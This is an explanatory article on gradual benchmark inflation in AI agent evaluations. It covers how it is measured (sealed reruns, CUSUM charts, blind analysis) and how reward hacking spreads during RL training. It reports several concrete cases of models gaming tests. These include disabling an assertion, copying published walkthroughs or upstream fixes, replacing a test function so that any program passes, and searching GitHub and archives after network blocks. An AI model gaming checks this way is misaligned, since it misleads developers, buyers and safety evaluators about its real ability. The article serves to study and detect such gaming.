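# Gradual benchmark inflation: how slow, steady score gains can hide gaming, and how audits reveal it

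## What is benchmark inflation, and when is it gradual?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems or track one system over time. Benchmark inflation is the part of a score that comes from shortcuts in the test instead of skill at the tasks. It is gradual when it grows in small steps, so the score rises much as it would if the system were improving. The problem is worst in tests of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps by running commands, reading files and sometimes browsing the web. An agent can explore the environment where the test runs, and it occasionally finds the answer or a weakness in the scoring.

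### One coding task from prompt to pass

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into a test for language models. The best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of them. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked. The research group Epoch AI estimates that an experienced engineer could finish around 90 percent of these in under an hour.

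One of the 500 tasks concerns an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. The assertion fails in certain cases because keys and values overlap, and the bug report suggests removing the duplicates. The harness, the software that runs the test, gives the agent this report and a copy of the code. It also sets the agent's tools, network access and time limit. The agent looks for the faulty file, edits it and submits its changes. The trajectory is everything the agent did and saw during that attempt.

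The verifier then decides whether the attempt passes. A verifier can be a script or another AI model acting as judge; on SWE-bench it is a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour of the code. Every task has at least one test that failed before the human programmer's repair and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests check that the rest of the software still works. If all of them pass, the task counts as resolved, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. (Terms vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the verifier a grader and the trajectory a transcript.)

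An agent that removes the duplicates passes. OpenAI's o4-mini also passed this task, but it did so by commenting out the assertion so that the line no longer ran. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, found the case by searching its old test records with an AI tool and having people confirm the hits. Both passes get the same score, but o4-mini's is an unearned pass, meaning one that the verifier accepted although the trajectory shows no real solution.

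### What a reported score contains

It helps to write the score as a sum:

reported score = ability + inflation + noise

Ability here means the average score the system would get on the same tasks, in the same harness, with the shortcuts closed. It depends on the harness as well as the model. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold, the part of the harness that gives the model its tools and steers it, moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Ability in this sense is also specific to the tasks in the test. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models (2026) separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Buyers usually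 care about generalized accuracy, which the score doesn't directly measure.

Inflation is the number of percentage points by which open shortcuts raise the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as *G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. The cleanest way to get the second score is a sealed rerun, which repeats the evaluation with the known shortcuts closed and everything else unchanged. Without some such comparison, an auditor can show that an agent used a shortcut, but not how much the shortcut raised the score.

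Counting unearned passes can overstate inflation, because the agent may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and 6 of those passes are unearned, its integrity gap, the share of passes that are unearned, is 10 percent. If evaluators then close the shortcuts and rerun the test, and the agent solves 4 of those 6 tasks honestly, its score falls from 60 to 58, so inflation was only 2 points.

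Noise is the variation between runs when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4 and 26.4 percent in a single setup. Even setting the model's randomness to zero did not make the results repeatable. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make software run faster, shows a similar spread, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three runs. Averaging many runs reduces noise but not inflation, because the shortcuts remain available in every run.

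If a model scores 63 where its predecessor scored 60, the three-point gain may come from skill, luck, a newly found shortcut or some mixture. No one can tell which from the two scores alone.

Inflation distorts the trend in benchmark scores only when it changes over time. A benchmark that overstates every system's score by 5 points gives the wrong level but the right slope, whereas growing inflation makes the slope too steep. Suppose five successive models score 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68, and each new model adds one point of ability and one point of inflation. Half of the rise is then spurious, but the curve is identical to one from models that really improved by two points each time. Each gain is on-trend, meaning no larger than earlier results had led observers to expect. Inflation is gradual in the full sense when it builds up through such gains, because no single result gives anyone a reason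 to investigate.

### Gaming and its two classes

Inflation usually comes from gaming, which means raising the score in a way that does not show the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines gaming by the AI model itself. A model cheats when it exploits "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" and so solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. The paper divides cheating into two classes.

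In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that reveals the solution and that it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. CAISI saw this on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the player must recover a secret string. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the secret string and submitted what it found. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 fetched the current version of a library it was supposed to repair and read how someone else had fixed the bug. Contamination can also happen without the internet, as in one Cybench task where the secret string was mistakenly left in a configuration file that agents could open.

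Grader gaming exploits the verifier instead. The evaluator wants the bug fixed, but the verifier checks only whether the tests pass. When o4-mini disabled an assertion, the tests passed but the bug remained. In another CAISI test, an agent had to use a specific software flaw to make a server hang. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring system accepted the result.

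The definition does not depend on what the model intended or understood. CAISI's *Background* explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent. This seems right for the purpose, because a model that copies a fix in good faith, when no rule forbade it, distorts the score as much as one that knows it shouldn't. "Gaming" is broader than CAISI's "cheating", since it also covers the people who build or run the system. "Reward hacking" means gaming by the AI system itself, during training or in a test.

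All of this is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Two things that look similar

Training-data contamination happens earlier, when the test questions or their answers end up in the text a developer trains the model on. The model may later recall them without looking anything up. OpenAI compares this to handing students the questions and answers before an exam. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company gave such contamination as a reason to give up its own benchmark.

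A sealed rerun can cut network access and delete leaked files, but it cannot remove what a model remembers, so recalled answers still count as ability. Detecting them requires new questions. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote a new set to match part of TruthfulQA, a public test about common misconceptions. They used four statistical checks to look for differences between the old and new questions, then gave both sets to twenty models. Some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. Haimes and colleagues also call this gap between scores on public and unseen questions benchmark inflation, but a sealed rerun does not measure it.

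Honest harness error, where the test is faulty but nobody has exploited it, can also be mistaken for gaming. Often the fault lowers the score. Claude Opus 4.5 first got 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found overly strict marking, ambiguous instructions and tasks that no one could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model got 95 percent. A jump of 53 points can therefore happen without any gaming. Faults can also raise the score. Shao and colleagues point out that if a verifier gives credit for an empty submission, the score is misleading even though the agent did nothing strategic. Fixing the verifier would lower the score, so the excess counts as inflation even though there was no gaming.

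### Three score curves

A score curve plots benchmark scores over training steps, model releases or successive submissions. Sudden and gradual inflation look somewhat different in each kind of curve.

Developers test saved copies of a model at intervals during training. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded when its attempt succeeds, which for coding usually means that the tests pass. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that learned to write the expected values directly into the program or to bypass the tests. If a model finds a bypass that works on nearly every task and training quickly reinforces it, the score jumps from one saved copy to the next. The inflation is gradual when a trick works on a few tasks and each saved copy uses it slightly more often than the last.

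When scores are compared across releases, each score comes from a different model, often from a different company. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model with 40 billion parameters, made a conspicuous jump by beating much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer then noticed that the test environment contained the project's later history, including the fixes, and that the model had been reading it. Steady rises attract less suspicion. OpenAI reports that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and that scores on its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, or about seven points a month. Observers who expect gains of that size would hardly notice two or three points of inflation in a new release.

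The third curve comes from a search in which an agent, or a team of people, repeatedly submits new versions of the same work and keeps what scores best. *InferenceBench* (2026) asks agents to speed up the software that serves a language model. One submission reported an unbelievable 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second because the agent's setup had subverted the speed measurement. It still passed the benchmark's quality check, with 122 correct answers where it needed 121.6. But if each of fifty submissions were 1 percent faster than the one before, every gain would look modest, and the last version would be 63 percent faster than the first. Some of those gains could come from better code, and others from dropping a safety check or tuning the program to the test's inputs.

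Why statistical alarms respond to the jump and miss the slow rise is a question of its own.

### Exemptions

Scores also rise because someone relaxes the rules. An exemption is any departure from a benchmark's standard rules that can raise a score. Common exemptions include skipping a task, extending a time limit, loosening a tolerance and allowing access to a website.

Many exemptions are legitimate. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives scores on the 484 tasks that work on Epoch's own machines. Extra time is reasonable when a slow server, rather than the agent, has used up the hour. One fault in CORE-Bench was that its grader rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991…, and loosening the tolerance was the correct fix. For cybersecurity tests, CAISI's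 *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* allows agents to install software packages and visit approved sites, after CAISI saw agents use the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation. CAISI's coding tests now run fully offline.

Even a justified exemption can change a score. A system that passes 70 percent of 477 tasks has solved about 334. If it would have failed all 23 of the missing tasks, its score on the full 500 would be 66.8 percent, so the omission adds at most 3.2 points. A stable list of exemptions does little harm to comparisons over time, as long as everyone skips the same tasks. The risk is that the list grows from one point on the curve to the next, or differs between laboratories without anyone noticing. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation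 set no clear standard, so CAISI learned of the difference only from transcripts the others had posted.

### What people decide with these scores

Buyers use benchmark scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. If two products are equally capable but one games the test, the buyer will see a difference in scores and may well pay more for the product that gamed it. CAISI likewise says that open loopholes unfairly penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

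Developers also use scores to decide what to do next. Bjarnason and colleagues note that a reported gain of 3 percent can be enough to justify adopting a new model or investing in a line of research. A developer who mistakes inflation for skill will keep the training method that produced it, so work on the next model will start from a method that rewards the shortcut.

Judgments about danger also rest partly on benchmark scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's procedure for deciding when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI says that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of it. Such forecasts depend on how fast scores rise, and gradual inflation distorts that rate. Evaluators who take the inflated rate at face value will predict a dangerous capability too early. Those who suspect inflation and guess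 at a correction may overcorrect and introduce safeguards too late for a real ability.

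## Why does a jump raise an alarm when a slow rise does not?

In May 2026 Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reported that a training run for its Laguna M.1 model had jumped 20 percent on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64 percent, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the team immediately suspected reward hacking because the gain was sudden and did not appear on other benchmarks. They easily found the cause, which was that the test environments still contained the fixes and the model was reading them.

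The staff closed that leak, then read samples of trajectories and found more gaming. Once the local copy of the fixes was gone, the agent tried to download the project from GitHub, and when GitHub was blocked, it searched package registries and web archives. Not every attempt worked, but Adams and colleagues describe the original leak as the shallowest of several layers, and they found similar behaviour on other benchmarks and in other companies' agents. The weekend's jump had given no sign of any of this. Someone had also publicly reported the SWE-Bench Pro leak the year before, so Poolside could have closed it earlier, but it was the jump that gave the staff a reason to look.

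If the model had learned to find the fixes on a few more tasks each week, the staff might not have had that reason. An invented example shows how much it matters how fast scores rise.

### The same ten points, fast and slow

Suppose a developer tests a model every week for forty weeks. Its real ability starts at 50 percent and rises by 0.25 points a week, so it ends at 60. Gaming adds another 0.25 points a week, so the final reported score is 70. Noise in the evaluations gives the weekly change a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of the changes fall within 2 points of the average. This is realistic, because Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points for single runs on SWE-bench Verified, and the difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of either score.

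The developer sets an alarm for any weekly gain above 6 points, which is three standard deviations. If all ten points of gaming arrive in a single week, chance variation would have to lower the measured gain by about 4 points to keep it under the limit. That happens roughly one time in fifty, so the alarm sounds about 98 percent of the time.

If the ten points are spread over the forty weeks, the average weekly gain is 0.5 points, so random variation must add another 5.5 to trigger the alarm. The chance of that is about 0.3 percent in any one week and about 11 percent over the whole period, if the weeks are independent. With honest growth alone, at 0.25 points a week, the alarm would still sound in about 8 percent of forty-week periods.

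An alarm that sounds almost as often for honest growth as for gaming is poor evidence of either. A developer who put the chance of gaming at 50 percent before an alarm should raise it only to 59 percent afterward. A stricter limit doesn't help much. At 4 points, the alarm sounds in about 81 percent of the periods with slow gaming, but also in 71 percent of the honest ones.

### Adding up small deviations

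Factories have long had the same trouble with machines that drift out of adjustment. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart, on which an engineer plots measurements around a centre line marking the expected value. The engineer investigates any point outside limits set above and below the line, commonly at three standard deviations. The developer's 6-point alarm is in effect a Shewhart chart of weekly changes. It can miss a slow rise because it checks each point separately, so forty points in a row can fall slightly above the centre line without raising an alarm.

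E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published an alternative in 1954, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The engineer keeps a running total of deviations from the expected value, so small deviations in the same direction add up. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a statistical software manual page, recommends this kind of chart for small shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, says its main use is detecting gradual shifts.

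The rule for watching a score that might be too high is

*C*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>t−1</sub> + *d*<sub>t</sub> − *k*)

Here *d*<sub>t</sub> is the reported score in week *t* minus the expected score. The allowance *k* stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and the total *C* never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when *C* passes a limit *h*. A common choice sets *k* at half the standard deviation of a single score and *h* at five times that deviation. In the example, a single score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so *k* is 0.7 and *h* is 7.

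Suppose the developer knows that the honest score starts at 50 and grows by 0.25 points a week. Ignoring noise, the reported score is 1 point too high in week 4, which adds 0.3 to the total, and 2 points too high in week 8, which adds 1.3. The total passes 7 in week 10, when gaming accounts for only 2.5 points of the score.

A simpler cumulative check is to measure the gain over the whole period, which is 20 points where honest growth would give 10. The noise in that total comes only from the first and last evaluations, so it is no larger than the noise in a weekly change, and the extra 10 points are 5 standard deviations. The 6-point limit that usually fails week by week works very well for the total gain. The table shows how often each rule raises an alarm at least once in the forty weeks.

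| Rule | Ten points of gaming in one week | Ten points spread over forty weeks | Honest growth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any weekly gain above 6 points | 98% | 11% | 8% |
| Any weekly gain above 4 points | over 99% | 81% | 71% |
| Total gain more than 6 points above known honest growth | 98% | 98% | 0.1% |

The last row depends on where the noise comes from. Measurement error does not accumulate, but real progress may also vary from week to week, and that variation does accumulate. If all of the 2-point variation were of that kind, the standard deviation of the forty-week gain would be nearly 13 points, and an excess of 10 points would not be unusual.

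A bigger difficulty is that the developer does not know the honest growth rate, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. Developers usually substitute a trend line through the scores already collected, much as quality engineers use a sloping centre line instead of a flat one for processes that are supposed to change. If the developer fits the line to the gamed curve, it rises by 0.5 points a week and the gamed scores scatter evenly around it, so neither a Shewhart chart nor a CUSUM chart detects the gaming.

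Fitting the line only to scores from before the gaming began is better in principle, but it requires knowing when the gaming began. With ten weekly scores, the slope also has a standard error of about 0.16 points a week, which is too large to distinguish 0.25 from 0.5 with much confidence. A later change of slope would be ambiguous anyway, since real progress can speed up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an example from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute estimates the length of hacking tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections. A CUSUM chart based on the November estimate would presumably have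 raised an alarm even without gaming.

### One curve, many explanations

No improvement to the charts can remove this difficulty. Ignoring noise, the reported score at time *t* is ability plus inflation, *A*(*t*) + *I*(*t*). If we add any amount *g*(*t*) to ability and subtract it from inflation, the sum is unchanged, so the new split fits every reported score equally well. In the example, ability might have risen from 50 to 70 with no gaming, risen to 60 with 10 points of gaming, stayed at 50 with 20 points of gaming, or even fallen.

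Benchmark scores alone do not show how much of a score comes from ability and how much from inflation. Statisticians say that the two are "not identified" by the data. More evaluations of the same kind would measure their sum more precisely but would not separate them. The only firm limit is that inflation cannot exceed the score, which is of little practical use.

People who are alarmed by a jump in scores usually assume that ability changes smoothly, so a sudden step must have some other cause, and gaming is an obvious candidate. Someone who assumed instead that gaming grows smoothly would have to read the same jump as a breakthrough in ability. Neither assumption helps identify the cause of a slow rise, because ability and gaming can both grow smoothly.

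Without an assumption, the developer needs a second measurement that responds differently to ability and to gaming. Poolside's staff could use the other benchmarks, where some of the gain should also have appeared if Laguna M.1 had really become so much better at programming. This comparison is harder to use on a slow rise. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a gain of 20 points on one and 10 on another over forty weeks would probably not seem odd. The other benchmarks may also be inflated, since Adams and colleagues saw agents searching for ready-made solutions on several of them. A sealed rerun is a more direct second measurement. In one, Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, saw Opus 4.8 Max fall from 87.1 to 73.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro.

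Even then, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a shortcut. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on the command line, Poolside's agent searched for similar problems and found a small program on its author's website. The program was related to the task but was not the answer. Adams and colleagues do not call this outright cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is important in software engineering. That seems right to me in the ordinary sense of the word, but a rerun without web access would remove such a pass along with the copied ones. How much of a score is counted as ability rather than inflation therefore depends partly on the evaluator's rules.

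### Does ability grow smoothly?

Some real gains are abrupt. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's hacking skills with those of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the FrontierCyber test, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. On a separate test, CyScenarioBench, the average rose from 27 to 59 percent. A developer with a 6-point alarm would have had to investigate each of these gains. A single shortcut probably doesn't explain gains across both tests and all three difficulty levels, though tests from the same evaluator could share a weakness.

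How abrupt a gain looks also depends on the metric and the time between measurements. AISI runs a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, so a chart of completed attacks goes from zero to 30 percent. The difference looks less abrupt in the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI calls the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "jumps". But successive releases may be months apart, and ability could have grown smoothly in training between them. A gain of 30 points between two releases is therefore weaker evidence of gaming than the same gain over a weekend in one training run.

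Gaming can appear suddenly or gradually. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict reward hacking before training starts, tracks the share of attempts that show hacking at each training step and defines onset as the first step at which that share reaches half. A model that rarely hacks at the start can still discover an exploit and quickly start using it more often, and repeated runs of the same training recipe can reach onset at different times. By contrast, the exploitation in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emerged gradually enough that the paper gives its onset as an interval.

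An alarm for jumps therefore flags some honest advances and misses some gaming. Flagging an honest advance does fairly little harm, since it only leads to an inspection. Missing gaming also distorts what people know about it. IQuest-Coder and Laguna M.1 attracted attention because their scores were surprising, and a model whose score rose slowly by the same method might never have been reported. The famous cases therefore don't show that gaming usually comes in jumps.

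### Expected results get less checking

Even without a formal alarm, people tend to check the results that surprise them. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes this habit in experimental computing. Researchers who expect a change to speed up a system readily accept results that agree, but go through the experiment step by step if the system turns out slower. In *Inside Out* (2025), a paper on data analysis, diagnosis likewise starts when a result deviates significantly from what the analyst expected. That is sensible advice, but an analyst who checks only after a deviation will never check a score that follows the expected trend.

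Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested the habit on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants first read the results of trials in which a teaching method had raised test scores. They then analysed data from an invented trial of a similar programme. As a trap, the data used 99 to mark a missing score, which the accompanying notes explained. The correct answer was an effect close to zero. Applicants who treated 99 as a real score would instead find a benefit of about the expected size if they were in one randomly chosen group, or a harm of about the same size if they were in the other.

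Among the applicants who could run the necessary analysis, 7.8 percent caught the error when it produced the expected result. When it produced an unexpected result, that share was about 1.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 18 percent. The evidence for this increase is rather thin. The comparison that Ferman and Finamor had planned gave an increase of 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance. They got 1.4 by adding a second comparison that they thought of only after the experiment, and the combined result is borderline statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.05). More skilled applicants caught the error more often, but there was no sign that their expectations affected them less.

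The low detection rates seem at least as important as the difference between them. Surprise makes a check more likely, but more than nine in ten applicants still missed the error when it produced a result that contradicted everything they had just read.

A surprising result can be welcome or unwelcome. The applicants were surprised by a programme that appeared to harm children, whereas Poolside's staff were surprised by a score that made their own model look good, and they investigated anyway. Ferman and Finamor suspect that favourable results also escape scrutiny, but their experiment did not test this. If they are right, a developer is less likely to question a slow rise in a benchmark score both because it expects the rise and because it wants it.

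In physics, selective checking may have been enough to produce a slow rise. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) said that later measurements were each a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right value. According to Feynman, physicists whose results were far above Millikan's looked for a mistake and found one, while those with closer results did not look so hard. If so, the physicists' expectations turned what should have been a jump into a rise over many years.

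Feynman gave no figures, but Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* compares past measurements of four quantities with the average published before each measurement and with the value accepted later. Chi-squared, a measure of total misfit, should be about 83 for their data if only chance is at work. It was 131 against the earlier averages and 250 against the final values, so the measurements were closer to what physicists already believed than to the values accepted later. Klein and Roodman caution that they picked the four quantities themselves, and that experiments that shared a technique could also have shared an unnoticed flaw.

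Recording errors give cleaner evidence, because people's records can be checked against a machine's. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* cites a 1978 review by Rosenthal of 21 psychology studies that made this comparison. Over about 140,000 observations, roughly two thirds of the errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the half expected from unbiased observers. This shows that expectations affect which errors people make, as well as which ones they later catch.

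Unequal checking could inflate a benchmark score even if no model gamed the test. Suppose each week a change to the harness wrongly moves the score by half a point, up or down with equal chance. If the staff repair 60 percent of the faults that lower the score but only 20 percent of those that raise it, the remaining faults push the score up by an average of 0.1 points a week, or 4 points in forty weeks. With the detection rates that Ferman and Finamor measured, the drift over the same period would be about 0.14 points. The size of the effect depends on how unequal a laboratory's checking is, and the job applicants they studied, who worked alone on a short task, are a poor guide to that.

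Physicists have responded with blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have finished checking the method. Jeng describes how William Fairbank's group used it after measuring electric charges very close to plus and minus one third of the electron's, as expected of free quarks. Other laboratories could not find free quarks, so the group added a secret random number to its data and repeated the calculations without knowing what the answer would be. When it removed the number, the charges came out at about 0.19 and 0.25, which matched no major theory.

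A benchmark team can apply the same principle by deciding how many trajectories to read before anyone sees the week's score, so that on-trend weeks get as much attention as surprising ones. Klein and Roodman point out that blinding removes only the bias that comes from the experimenter's expectations. It would not close any shortcuts, but it would ensure that someone looks at the evidence. At the end of the forty-week example, gaming supplies 10 of the 70 points, so at least one pass in seven is unearned. A reviewer who reads twenty passes chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of reading at least one unearned pass, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

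## How does gaming grow during a model's training?

The forty-week example assumed that gaming adds a quarter of a point to the score every week. Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of growth without anyone intending it, because every training step makes rewarded behaviour slightly more common, including behaviour that should not have been rewarded.

### How a rare trick spreads

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. Each problem comes with a note that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but the model cannot see that function. If the model writes its own function with the same name, the environment runs it instead of the real tests, so any program passes if the model's function checks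 nothing.

At each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares the attempts at each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The size of the change depends on how many standard deviations the reward is from the average for that problem. If 15 attempts fail and one passes by replacing the tests, that attempt's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If eight of the others had solved the problem honestly, it would be only 0.9 above. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on problems that the model cannot yet solve.

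This may be why the trick took hold less often and later on easier problems. All ten unmonitored runs on hard problems ended up with more cheating attempts than correct ones, compared with six of ten on an easier set. Where cheating did take hold on the easier set, it came about 70 steps later on average. Across the 325 training runs behind *SimHack*, hacking also began earlier when problems went from easy to hard than it did with many other orders, possibly because honest solutions became scarce late in training.

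Training can reinforce a trick only after the model has tried it. If the model replaces the tests once in a thousand attempts, a step with 256 attempts has about a 23 percent chance of containing an example, so when gaming starts depends partly on luck. In the *SimHack* runs, hacking began earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. The rate of hacking before training did not reliably predict how fast it would grow, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach hacking in half of their attempts. The most common shortcut did not always become the dominant one. In one environment, the model could pass by satisfying a few visible example tests. Faulty programs that happened to pass them were fairly common, but a much rarer shortcut, writing the expected answers into the code, came to dominate.

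Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an equation for what happens after the trick has appeared. The change in the average level of a trait equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which a training step changes each output's probability. Biologists know this as the Price equation and use it to describe natural selection. If a trait is either present or absent, and *h* is the share of outputs that have it, the equation becomes

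Δ*h* = *h*(1 − *h*)(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *w*<sub>1</sub> is the average factor for outputs with the trick, and *w*<sub>0</sub> is the average for outputs without it. Growth is slow when *h* is near zero, because few outputs contain the trick, and slow again when *h* is near one, because few outputs without it are left to replace.

Suppose a trick starts in one output in a thousand and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.05. It takes 97 steps to reach 10 percent of outputs, another 45 to reach half and another 45 to reach 90 percent. Its share grows by at most about 1.2 percentage points per step. If each step multiplies the odds by only 1.01, the maximum is about 0.25 points per step, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 440 steps. In real training, the multiplier changes as the model changes. Soubki and colleagues present their equation as a way to account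 for past changes rather than forecast future ones.

A benchmark score can rise smoothly even though each attempt either passes or fails, because the score is an average over many attempts. If a model passes ten tasks of a 500-task benchmark by cheating at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and fifteen at the next, and would otherwise have failed them all, the extra cheating raises the score by one percentage point. This requires the benchmark's verifier to accept the same trick as the training verifier, which is plausible when both run the same kind of tests.

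### Earlier evidence of smooth and sudden change

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against reward models, which predict how a person would rate an answer. Human ratings are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the person, and smaller proxy models learned to imitate it. When reinforcement learning maximised the proxy's score, the gold score followed the curve

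*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score rises, flattens out and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising and gives no sign of the turn. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same pattern in newer forms of training. A high reward usually goes with real quality early on, and the link breaks as optimisation gets stronger.

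*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that gaming can increase abruptly as models get larger. In one of the paper's simulations, an AI system controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the traffic reasonably well. Larger ones learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that cars on the motorway could go fast, and journeys took much longer. Pan and colleagues called such changes phase transitions and pointed out that extrapolating a trend would not predict them.

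Gao and colleagues measured the total loss of quality but did not separate the shortcuts that caused it or identify when each began. Newer experiments can do both. The traffic result compared separately trained networks of different sizes, so it could not show how one network changes from step to step. Step-by-step records now show that gaming can spread through a training run quickly or over hundreds of steps, depending on the shortcut.

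### A judge with a known bias

The clearest of these records come from CHERRL, an experimental environment introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based training, an AI judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria, so developers can train models on tasks such as medical advice, where no script can check the answer. The judge may have hidden preferences, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, which make it hard to tell how much of a rising score comes from quality. CHERRL avoids this problem by adding a preference that the researchers chose.

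One judge scores the answer as usual. A second judge looks for a single feature and awards a bonus if it finds it:

*J*<sub>biased</sub> = *J*<sub>unbiased</sub> + *α* · *b*

The bonus *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and the weight *α* is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers used four features. The lexical bias rewards particular words, such as a closing "feel free" on medical questions. The tone bias rewards kind phrases such as blessings, the self-praise bias rewards answers that contain claims of their own quality, and the format bias rewards a fixed three-part structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions.

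The reward gap *G*(*t*) is the average of *J*<sub>biased</sub> − *J*<sub>unbiased</sub> over all outputs at training step *t*, which is the part of the average score that comes from the bonus. With *α* at 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20 percent of outputs earn the bonus. The first judge's mistakes cancel out in the subtraction, so they don't affect *G*. They could affect the researchers' conclusion that quality has stopped improving, so two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

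Shortcut prevalence, *M*(*t*), is the percentage of top-scoring outputs in which a text-matching rule finds the feature. An output is top-scoring if its biased score is at least 0.99. With the bonus, a mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.5 can reach that threshold.

The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first step where the gap and the prevalence, both smoothed over five steps, exceed set thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations, with gap thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalence thresholds of 15 to 30 percent. They use the most frequent result as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results as the ends of an interval around it.

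| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
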